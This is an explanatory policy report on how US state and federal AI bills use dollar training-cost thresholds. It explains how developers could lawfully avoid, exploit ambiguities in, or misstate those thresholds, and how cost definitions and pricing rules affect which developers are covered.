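# Gaming, evasion and verification of dollar training-cost thresholds in AI law

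## What dollar training-cost thresholds are and where they stand

A dollar training-cost threshold makes a law apply to an AI developer once its spending on computing for training passes a certain amount. Several American bills use one to decide which developers must meet safety requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing severe risks or reporting dangerous incidents to the state. The usual figure is $100 million. In practice the developer calculates its own costs, so the threshold's effectiveness depends on how well the law defines cost and whether anyone outside the company can check the calculation.

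### Training runs and what they cost

An AI model of the kind these bills cover contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, a program runs data through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. A period of such training is called a training run. Developers make many runs, including small experiments and runs that fail, before the final training run that produces the model. They often train that model further, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to raise the scores.

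Compute is the computing work that training takes. Engineers can count it in operations (often abbreviated FLOP), each a single arithmetic step by a chip. The figure that recurs in legislation is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. They can also count it in chip-hours, one chip running for one hour, which is how cloud companies usually rent out their hardware. Converting operations into chip-hours requires the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak which the run actually achieves. The cost then follows:

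cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and a training run achieves 40% of it. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly four weeks on 100,000 chips. This costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and about $97 million at $1.40, so the same model would cross a $100 million threshold only at the higher price.

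Legislatures use dollar thresholds mainly to reach the biggest spenders and leave everyone else alone. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's press release for a federal bill, cosponsor Scott Franklin argues that tying coverage to large research and development investments confines the rules to a handful of companies and spares startups. A threshold set only in operations cannot do this for long, because 10^26 operations cost less as chips improve, and smaller developers can then afford to reach it. Dollars are also practical because companies already keep accounts in them and auditors already know how to read those accounts.

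The drawback is that as compute gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so a fixed dollar threshold exempts steadily more powerful models. The obvious alternative is a revenue threshold, which also picks out rich companies and is harder to dispute. California chose one for SB 53, its law on frontier AI (the most capable models). The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes that law's test of $500 million in annual revenue as a way to reach "well-resourced" developers.

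### The bills and their status

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, included a $100 million training-cost threshold in 2024. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, adopted the same figure, but an amendment, *S. 8828*, later removed it. The Michigan Legislature's *artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act* (2025) sets its threshold only in dollars, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* includes a dollar threshold as an alternative to one based on computing operations. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets thresholds in the billions of dollars and counts AI development spending in general, including training.

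| Text | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations **and** more than $100 million for one model | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | More than 10^26 operations **and** more than $100 million for one model | Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025; the 2026 amendment replaced it |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need over $500 million in annual revenue; no cost test | Law, with effect from 1 January 2027 |
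| Michigan HB 4668 | At least $5 million for one model **and** at least $100 million for all models within 12 months | Went to the House Judiciary Committee on 24 June 2025; no sign of enactment by October 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | More than 10^26 operations **or** more than $100 million for one model | A bill; the frontier AI law that Illinois enacted is a different one, SB 315 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | More than 10^26 operations **and**, over 36 months, revenue above $50 million **and** spending of at least $1 billion; an upper tier starts at revenue above $5 billion **and** spending of at least $10 billion | Before House committees since 23 July 2026; still pending in September 2026 |

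*Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 survey from the Washington think tank AEI, lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted frontier AI laws. Michigan is not on the list, although the duties in its HB 4668 would have started on 1 January 2026.

The federal bill is the one still under consideration. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 16 September, its sponsors were still urging House leaders to take up AI legislation, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported the next day that none of the AI bills that had left committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

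Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill describes a clause that would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause targets. If the bill passes, spending tiers would replace revenue tests nationwide. A Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds to account for cheaper hardware, better algorithms and inflation, but could not lower them.

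Illinois bill SB 3444 would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harms, provided that they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer might therefore want to be above the cost threshold, and any temptation to misstate its training cost would be to overstate it.

### "And" versus "or"

Most of these triggers combine two or more tests. If the tests are joined by "and", a developer can avoid the duties by staying under the threshold in any one of them, but if they are joined by "or", it has to stay under the threshold in all of them.

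Two hypothetical models show how legal definitions of a frontier model differ. Training the first takes 2 × 10^26 operations on cheap compute and costs $80 million. Training the second takes only 8 × 10^25 operations but costs $130 million because its chips run at low utilisation. Both are frontier models under Illinois SB 3444, but neither is under the RAISE Act as passed, because the first fails the Act's cost test and the second fails its compute test.

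A dollar test after "and" can therefore only remove models that the operation count would have caught. In the worked example above, a run of exactly 10^26 operations costs $100 million when a chip-hour costs $1.44. Below that price, the dollar test, which was meant to spare small developers, sets the boundary for large ones. At half that price, a developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 operations and still be outside the law. Any weakness in the cost rule therefore weakens the whole trigger. With "or", a developer gains nothing from a low cost figure once its model has passed 10^26 operations.

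The RAISE Act as passed imposed duties on a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models. The spending condition added nothing for a company with an ordinary frontier model, since that model alone had already cost more than $100 million. It made a difference to companies whose only frontier models came from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a larger one), because distilled models could count as frontier models from a cost of $5 million.

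Michigan's bill also applies only to developers that meet two tests, but both are in dollars, so its coverage depends entirely on how costs are calculated. A developer that spent $90 million on a single model in a year, and nothing on others, would not be covered, regardless of how many computing operations that money paid for.

The FRONTIER Act combines tests of training operations, AI spending and revenue, and revenue may be the easiest threshold to stay below. A young company could spend $3 billion on developing AI, train a model far above 10^26 operations, and still not be a "large frontier developer" if it had taken in less than $50 million over the previous three years. The operation count alone would still make it a "frontier developer", which must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Companies that also meet the spending and revenue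 tests must publish a risk framework, register and pay for a yearly audit. Those in the upper tier face continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

### Eight days in force

On the dates alone, a training-cost test was formally law in New York for eight days in March 2026. Under its original text, the RAISE Act took effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) dates the signing to 19 December 2025, which makes the ninetieth day 19 March 2026, the same date the law firm Alston & Bird gave its clients. Governor Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment removed the cost test and moved the start of the law to 1 January 2027.

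There is some doubt about what took effect on 19 March. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* lists the Act as in force from that day, but a second entry in the tracker, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*, treats it as the start of a grace period. Developers also had little reason to prepare for the cost thresholds. On 2 January, the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explained that lawmakers had agreed to replace them with a revenue test, and it analysed the law as if they had already done so. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advised companies to prepare for the amended version, with enforcement from January 2027.

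No other cost test has come closer to being applied. California's SB 1047 was vetoed, and the state's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, uses computing operations and revenue instead. Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), so nobody has yet had to comply with it, whatever its trigger. New York opened registration for large frontier developers in November 2026, and its attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit the following week, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Those officials will look at revenue when they decide who should have registered.

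There is almost no compliance record to study, because eight days was too short for audits or for a court to settle what counts as a reasonable assessment of cost. Even if the original Act had lasted longer, it might not have produced much data, because it did not require developers to report their cost figure.

The case about gaming therefore has to rest on other evidence. The wording of the bills shows what a developer could lawfully leave out of the training-cost total, and technical facts about training show whether it could do so without making the model worse. Evidence of actual conduct has to come from other legal thresholds, such as the $10,000 limit above which American banks must report cash transactions. Some customers split their deposits to stay below it, a practice lawyers call structuring. But bank customers are very different from AI companies, and their behaviour doesn't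 show how many developers would try something similar.

### Error, avoidance, exploited ambiguity and evasion

Outsiders can't tell a developer that has wrongly stayed out of a law from one that is rightly outside it, because neither has registered or published anything. The reason may be an honest mistake, a lawful plan, a convenient reading of an unclear rule, or a lie. The examples below use the $100 million test in the RAISE Act as passed, which valued compute at published cloud prices "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training".

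A developer can underestimate its training cost by honest mistake. For example, it might average the rental prices it can find and put its run at $98 million, but overlook two large cloud companies whose prices would have raised the figure to $103 million. It may not have broken the law, because the definition measures cost by the developer's own assessment, as long as that assessment is reasonable.

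Avoidance means lawfully keeping the cost of training below the threshold. For example, a developer with the money for a $120 million run might plan a $90 million run instead and record its cost accurately. If the model is weaker as a result, legislators may have little reason to object. Avoidance becomes a problem for the law when the developer finds a way to get the same model at a lower counted cost.

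Developers could exploit an ambiguity in the original Act, which counted compute used in the "final training run" without specifying whether that included reinforcement learning after the main run. A developer that spent $85 million on the main run and $30 million on reinforcement learning could count only the $85 million. A court might reject that reading, but until one did, the developer could openly defend it as arguable. The amended Act removes this doubt for its operation count, which expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

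In a case of evasion, a developer knows that its run cost $130 million but records $95 million. Better drafting would have settled the reinforcement learning dispute, and clearer guidance on prices might have prevented the honest mistake, but neither addresses a deliberately false entry. To catch one, a regulator needs evidence that the developer does not control, such as a cloud company's invoices, or an auditor with access to the underlying logs.

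## Which spending counts as training cost

The meaning of a $100 million threshold depends on which spending the law counts. Lawmakers can count only the final training run, which gives the lowest figure. They can instead count all compute used in the project, including experiments that guided the design, failed runs and the production of training data. Or they can count all development spending, which adds salaries, data licences, security and other non-compute costs.

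### New York's change of wording

New York's legislature narrowed the definition of compute cost while the RAISE Act was still a bill. The Senate's March 2025 text included the cost of all compute "used in training a model", but the version that passed, S6953B, counted only compute used in "the final training run of a model".

The change clearly excluded failed attempts from the training cost. If a developer abandoned a run halfway and started the same model again, the state could have argued under the original wording that the abandoned run was part of training the model. S6953B rules that argument out. It was already doubtful that the original wording covered small experiments, because each trains a different model from the one the developer eventually releases. It also didn't clearly cover the production of synthetic data (training material that another AI model writes), since this involves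 running a model, not training one. New York therefore never had a rule that counted the whole project, though its first draft came closer.

Under S6953B, a developer might not know which run was the final one until it decided which model to release. The limit to the final run applied only to cost. The bill's operation count covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which could include earlier runs. But a model not distilled from a frontier model had to meet both tests, so it fell outside the definition if its final run cost less than $100 million, however many operations the developer had used.

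The first draft also based fines on the total compute cost that a developer reported for its frontier models, with a maximum of 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for later ones. Even a developer that was certainly covered would therefore have had a reason to keep the total low. The version that passed replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which equal 5% and 15% of $200 million.

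### One project, five totals

In a hypothetical project, a developer produces one model, without distillation and with well over 10^26 operations. It spends $30 million on small experiments, $12 million on a failed full-size run, $14 million on generating synthetic data, $78 million on the main run and $16 million on reinforcement learning afterwards. It values all of this compute at the same price. It also spends $85 million on staff, data licences, security and testing.

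| What the law counts | Calculation ($ million) | Total | Over $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run, main run only | 78 | $78 million | No |
| Final training run, including reinforcement learning | 78 + 16 | $94 million | No |
| Compute used in training the model, including the failed run | 78 + 16 + 12 | $106 million | Yes |
| All compute in the project | 78 + 16 + 12 + 14 + 30 | $150 million | Yes |
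| All development spending | 150 + 85 | $235 million | Yes |

The finished model is the same in every row. The failed run could take the project over the threshold under New York's original wording, but under the wording that passed, the developer stays outside the law however a court classifies reinforcement learning.

The final-run boundary also gives developers a reason to move work out of the final run, which would be avoidance rather than evasion. A developer that expects its main run to cost $105 million might spend more on synthetic data and then train for less time on the better data. The project as a whole may be no cheaper, but less of its cost counts toward the threshold.

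Preparatory work, such as generating synthetic data, can be substantial. In a joint post with writers from Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example. According to the post, pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a very large body of data, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. By 2025, compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, was growing about tenfold every three to five months. A law that doesn't make clear whether reinforcement learning counts could therefore miss a growing share of the cost.

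### The industry's case for a narrow count

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents large AI developers, gives the most detailed defence of a narrow boundary. Its *Issue Brief* recommends leaving discarded versions and branches out of a model's training compute, on the grounds that the finished model does not explicitly include information from them. It would also exclude recomputation, in which chips save memory by repeating some calculations instead of storing the results. Recomputation does not make the model more capable. But if a developer joins several separately trained models and trains the result further, the compute for all of them counts under the guidance.

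These are good reasons if the count is meant to estimate a model's capabilities. Two identical models are equally capable even if one developer discarded three runs along the way. But the Forum wrote its guidance for operation counts, whereas dollar thresholds are meant to identify the biggest spenders. A company that can afford to lose $12 million on a failed run has more money than the cost of its final run suggests.

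Excluding recomputation is also harder to justify when the threshold is in dollars. In the extreme case where a run repeats its whole forward pass (the calculation that turns an input into an output), about a quarter of its operations are recomputation. Deducting a quarter of the cost would reduce the counted cost of a $120 million run to $90 million, even though the developer needed all of those chip-hours to train the model.

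The Frontier Model Forum would accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. For most models, this would not affect whether the law applies. But near a $100 million threshold, a developer could report a true cost of $104 million as $99 million, so a legislature that adopted the rule would need to specify that approximations may only round the figure up.

### The case for counting the whole project

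Supporters of a project-wide count point out that discarded experiments shape the final model, even though none of their weights end up in it. Developers run them to find out which designs and data work. Without them, the final run would probably produce a worse model or need more compute to produce the same one. A project-wide count also gives developers less to gain from relabelling runs, because experiments, failed runs and final runs all go into the same total.

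Such a count would need some exemptions, including one for resources that anyone can get free, such as open datasets and models with public weights. Without it, a start-up that spent $50,000 adapting a free model might have to count the $200 million that another company had spent training it. The exemption would have to exclude models that the developer or an affiliate had released. Otherwise, a company could publish an expensive model and then build on it without counting the cost of training the original.

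Another exemption would cover work that only reduces risk, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, so that a developer near the threshold has no reason to cut back on safety. A lot of reinforcement learning makes a model both safer and more useful, and exempting all of it would give developers a reason to describe ordinary product work as safety work. In the invented project, though, exemptions would have to remove $50 million, a third of the compute, to bring the total down to the threshold.

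A harder problem with a project-wide count is that the first company to build a certain kind of model usually has to experiment more than later ones, which can read the published research, avoid approaches that failed and build a similar model for much less. The count might then cover the first company and exempt the later ones, even though their models pose the same risks. The Forum's approach treats them more evenly. This objection to a project-wide count is serious if the law mainly targets dangerous capabilities, but weaker if the dollar test is there to spare companies that can't afford to comply.

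Lawmakers would also have to decide where a project begins. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a book-length argument for limits on advanced AI, proposes counting a computation if changing its result could have changed what the model produces. This would include data preparation and any other AI models that contributed. Computation that came before a person significantly changed the input would not count. An experiment that researchers study before choosing a design would probably be excluded, but it would probably count if an AI agent ran it and adjusted the design by itself. A developer's counted compute could therefore rise when it automated its research, even if it ran no more experiments.

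European regulators count more than the final training run but less than the whole project. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and one of its recitals refers to activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found no scientific consensus on which activities to include. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the later guidelines count computation that contributes directly to changes in a model's parameters, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

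Applied to dollars, the European approach would put the invented project at $108 million, counting the main run, reinforcement learning and synthetic data but presumably not the failed run or the experiments. That is over the threshold, though the spending counted differs from that under New York's original wording. The Joint Research Centre warns that any definition will encourage developers to find designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose, and that regulators will have to keep revising it.

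### How much spending lies outside the final run

How much the choice of boundary matters depends on how much compute developers use outside the final run. An older estimate, from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), is that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. It was based on a few models whose developers had published some details. For example, the developers of OPT-175B, a Meta language model, estimated that their total cost was about twice that of their largest run.

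Newer figures suggest a much bigger gap at the company level. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. This is the best available breakdown for a leading developer, but it is an outside estimate and covers only one year. The breakdown may also have changed as spending grew. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at roughly $50 billion, about three times its 2025 budget.

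Denain and Wu also examined two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the training cost of each company's published models from the number of operations and a range of assumed utilisation rates and rental prices. By these estimates, final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

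The company-level figures are not directly comparable with the older median of 2.2. They include research that served several models or none, some of which a project-wide count would leave out. They also measure money, and the ratios would be lower if measured in operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Still, the ratios differ too much between companies for a legislature to convert one boundary into another with a single multiplier. For every $100 million spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute in total, while MiniMax spent about $440 million.

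### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known example of a narrow count is the figure of less than $6 million for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at the end) took 5,000.

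DeepSeek said this total excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excluded the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning ability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports figures that suggest how much such a model adds. Training a first version took 512 chips about 198 hours, training R1 itself took the same chips about 80 hours, and creating training data took 5,000 chip-hours. That is about 147,000 chip-hours, or roughly $295,000 at the same $2 per chip-hour, on top of the cost of the V3 base model from which R1 started. This sum excludes the company's preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

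Outside estimates are far higher, but they cover DeepSeek's hardware as a whole. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the company's hardware spending over its history at well above $500 million. It estimates the total capital cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million for operating them. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and the two used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research. The estimates therefore show that $5.6 million could not have built a company like DeepSeek, but the cost of V3 cannot be worked out from them.

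Outsiders may also have overestimated the cost of R1. Before DeepSeek published any compute figures, Patel and colleagues took their absence as a sign that R1 had used a large amount of compute. The Joint Research Centre cited an estimate that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute, whereas DeepSeek's figures imply about 5% of the chip-hours. Nobody outside the company has complete records to check either number.

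If V3's training took the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would have cost about $58 million. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that even a project-wide count might have left V3 below $100 million. A test based on the company's total spending over several years would have been much more likely to cover DeepSeek.

### Counting all development spending

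The federal bill uses a company-wide test of this kind, so a developer does not have to separate one model's costs from another's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, counts "AI-related development expenditures". These are amounts paid or incurred that are attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. The developer adds up its own spending and that of its affiliates over the previous 36 months, and whether it meets the threshold can change on the first day of each month.

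The definition applies equally whether a company expenses or capitalises an amount. A company that expenses a purchase charges all of it against profit at once, while one that capitalises it records an asset and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. Suppose a developer buys $900 million of chips, uses them only for research and spreads the cost evenly over five years. After three years, it will have charged $540 million against profit. The FRONTIER Act would apparently count the full $900 million from the date of purchase, so the developer could not lower its total by choosing a longer life for its chips. The drawback is that the whole amount would drop out of the total after 36 months, even if the chips were still training models.

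AI policy analyst Dean Ball relied on accounting standards instead in his draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which uses the same figure of $1 billion over 36 months. The draft counts "GAAP-recognized expenditures predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development. GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles) is the set of standards American companies use for their financial statements. Spending on staff, data and contractors counts, but general corporate overhead does not. A developer that newly crosses the threshold would have to publish its safety framework within 120 days after the crossing first appears in its audited accounts.

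Ball's approach has the advantage of using figures that an outside auditor has already examined, but it is slower. A developer that passed $1 billion in February might not have audited accounts showing this until the following spring, whereas the FRONTIER Act would count it as over the threshold on 1 March. The draft also leaves open whether a capitalised purchase counts when the company buys it or only as its cost is charged to the profit and loss account.

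Accounting standards do not settle such questions as neatly as the draft assumes. *How to account for AI spend under US GAAP*, by the accounting firm Crowe, explains that existing rules do not always fit AI development and that several sets of them can apply to a single programme. A revised rule on software costs will change the treatment again for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027. Kruger's *Accounting for AI Data and Consumption Cost* (2026) states that companies generally expense data they generate themselves but can capitalise purchased data that has an alternative future use. Two developers could therefore each spend $100 million on data and report very different amounts for the year, although the FRONTIER Act would treat them alike.

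A broad boundary avoids most disputes about which run was the final one, but it creates others about what spending is for. Suppose a company uses a $100 million group of chips 45% of the time for research and 55% for answering customers' requests. The natural reading of the FRONTIER Act is that $45 million counts. Under Ball's version, the company might not have to count any of it, because research is not the predominant use, but a small shift in workload toward research could make the full $100 million count.

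The two texts also differ on which AI work counts. Ball includes only frontier research, so companies could dispute whether a given project qualifies. The FRONTIER Act covers all AI development, so a large company with a single frontier model would also have to include its spending on work such as fraud detection or warehouse robots. Companies could also dispute whether to count the shares that AI researchers often receive as part of their pay. Accounting standards treat shares given to employees as an expense, but a developer could argue that it has not "paid or incurred" anything if no cash has left the company.

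Spending on security and evaluation counts towards the federal total, so a developer at $980 million could cross the $1 billion line by spending $25 million on protecting its model weights. This gives the developer some reason to delay the work, which an exemption for risk reduction would avoid. The effect is probably small at this scale, and counting everything spares regulators from deciding which work is really about safety.

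Disputes over shared chips could involve far more money, and financial accounts alone will not resolve them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies use common standards to account for money but have none for compute. An invoice or balance sheet can show what a group of chips cost, but an auditor would also need the developer's own logs of which jobs the chips ran to work out how much of that cost belongs to research.

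## Which price is put on the compute

Rental prices for the same chip differ by provider, contract and month, so even after a law has settled which compute counts, a developer's choice of price can decide whether a run costs more than $100 million. The cost formula given earlier multiplies a run's chip-hours by the price per chip-hour, so a run crosses the threshold when the price is above $100 million divided by its chip-hours, which is the break-even price.

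### Break-even prices for two chips

Nvidia's H100, an older chip that many developers still rent, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70.2 million chip-hours, so the run costs more than $100 million only if the price is above about $1.42 per chip-hour. This break-even price falls to $1.07 at 30% utilisation, when the run takes 93.6 million chip-hours, and rises to $1.78 at 50%.

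The newer B200 reaches about 2,250 trillion operations per second in the same format. A run on it would take 30.9 million chip-hours and break even at $3.24 per chip-hour. Some developers, including DeepSeek, do much of their training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs twice as fast on a B200. If such a run also achieved 40% of peak speed, it would take 15.4 million chip-hours and break even at $6.48. Both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so switching to 8-bit roughly halves the cost of reaching 10^26 operations.

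Late-2026 rental prices are mostly well above these levels. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, citing an unnamed benchmark. Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gave B200 prices from two firms that track the market, $6.62 from SemiAnalysis and $8.92 from Ornn.

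| Chip and number format | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Break-even price | Rental price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70.2 million | $1.42 | $2.95 | $207 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 30.9 million | $3.24 | $6.62 to $8.92 | $204 million to $275 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 15.4 million | $6.48 | $6.62 to $8.92 | $102 million to $138 million |

Three months earlier, the SemiAnalysis price was $5.52 and the Ornn price was $6.38. At those prices, the 8-bit run would have cost $85 million or $98 million, both below the threshold.

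A fixed dollar threshold normally loosens over time as compute gets cheaper, but in 2026 compute prices rose. In June, 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese financial news item based on an unnamed research report, reported that one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour and B200 rentals from $2.63 to $5.10. At $2.63 an hour, $100 million buys about 1.2 × 10^26 operations on B200s in 16-bit arithmetic, but at $5.10 it buys only about 6.4 × 10^25. The Michigan bill has no threshold based on operations, so a price rise like that would roughly halve the amount of compute needed to bring a developer under it.

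The rise may not last. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. The two index firms that Сизов quotes saw no lasting weakness, and Ornn described only a one-time dip in on-demand rentals.

### Three pricing clauses

Three of the state texts examined here have a published pricing clause: SB 1047, the RAISE Act as passed and Michigan's HB 4668. All three use a market-price rule, which values compute at cloud rental prices regardless of what the developer paid. Their wording differs in ways that matter when a model's training cost is near the threshold.

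| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, as passed | Michigan HB 4668 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of price | "average market prices" | "average published market prices" | "prevailing market prices" |
| Country | Not stated | United States | United States |
| Date | Start of training | Start of training | When the developer used the compute |
| Who assesses it | The developer, reasonably | The person doing the training, reasonably | Not stated |

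The word "published" in the New York State Senate's text points to prices anyone can look up, such as the rates on a cloud company's website. Using these makes the calculation easier to repeat, but large customers often negotiate lower private rates. The Michigan Legislature's word, "prevailing", suggests the price buyers typically pay, which may be closer to the actual cost but harder to find. It also leaves unclear whether to take an average. SB 1047 didn't name a country, so a developer could have argued for including cheaper foreign providers.

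The New York definition describes compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute" before it refers to published prices. A developer that trained on free cloud credits might therefore argue that it incurred no cost. A court would probably reject this argument, because the reference to published prices would have little purpose if the actual payment determined the cost. SB 1047 and the Michigan bill avoid the argument by pricing a quantity of computing power without mentioning payment.

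California's dollar threshold would also have changed each year from 2026, in line with the state's consumer price index, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech pointed out that a state agency could change the operation count but not the dollar figure. But consumer prices have little to do with chip rents. With inflation of 3%, the threshold would have risen from $100 million to $103 million in a year when some B200 rents nearly doubled.

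### The pricing date

Suppose a developer uses 10 million chip-hours a month for six months. The rental price is $1.80 per chip-hour in the first month and falls by 10 cents each month after that. The run costs $108 million at the starting price, but $93 million if each month's use is priced at that month's rate. It would therefore be over $100 million under the New York and California clauses but under $100 million under Michigan's.

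When prices rise, the effect is reversed. If the 8-bit B200 run is spread evenly over the three months in which Ornn's price went from $6.38 to $8.92, and the price rose steadily, the run costs $98 million at the starting price and $118 million at the prices in force as the developer used the chips.

The day on which compute is priced can also matter. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that the cloud company Nebius was raising its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October. At Nebius's rates alone, a run worth $90 million on 30 September would have been worth $105 million to $109 million the next day. An average over many providers would have changed much less.

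SB 1047's use of the price at the start of training made sense because some of its duties, including cybersecurity protections and a written safety protocol, applied before training began. A developer needed to know by then whether its planned run was covered. An earlier draft, quoted by thezvi in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, was less clear. It had the developer assess prices "at the time of training", which could mean any point in a run lasting months. The RAISE Act's main duties applied only before deployment, so New York could have used a later date and developers would still have known in time whether they were covered.

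Using the starting price gives the developer some control, since the developer decides when to start. Few companies would delay an important model for months to get a lower price on paper. A more likely dispute is over what counts as the start. If a developer begins a run in March, abandons it and begins again in July, it could argue for either month. New York's clause makes this worse by counting the compute in the final run but taking the price from the start of "training such model". A drafter could tie both the compute and the price to the final run, or price compute in the month it is used, as Michigan in effect does. Monthly pricing leaves developers less certain at the outset, but Michigan's test adds up 12 months of compute anyway, so a developer near the threshold would already need a running total.

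### What a market-price rule neutralises

The main advantage of a market-price rule is that private deals don't affect the result. In the table below, five hypothetical developers each use 70.2 million H100 chip-hours. The market price is $2.74 per chip-hour, so each run counts as costing $192 million.

| How the developer gets the compute | Own cost | Cost at market price |
|---|---|---|
| Rents at a 50% discount for a large order | $96 million | $192 million |
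| Has $120 million of free cloud credits and pays for the rest | $72 million | $192 million |
| Gives the cloud company shares instead of money | No cash; depends on the value of the shares | $192 million |
| Rents from a company in the same group at $1 an hour | $70 million | $192 million |
| Uses chips that it owns | $98 million | $192 million |

Under an own-cost rule, the first, second, fourth and fifth developers would all be below $100 million. The third could be too if it valued its shares low enough, and a private company's shares have no market price to check that valuation against.

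The figure for owned chips depends on an accounting estimate of how long they will last. It is based on a cost of $35,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network, a four-year life and 80% use. That comes to $1.25 per hour of use, plus 15 cents for power and upkeep. If the developer expects the chips to last five years, the same run costs $81 million, and if it expects three years, $127 million. All three lifetimes might be defensible in a set of accounts, but the choice would not affect the figure under a market-price rule.

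The federal FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", so discounts and credits could lower a developer's total. But its lower threshold is $1 billion over three years, and few companies could get under that through a discount on one training run.

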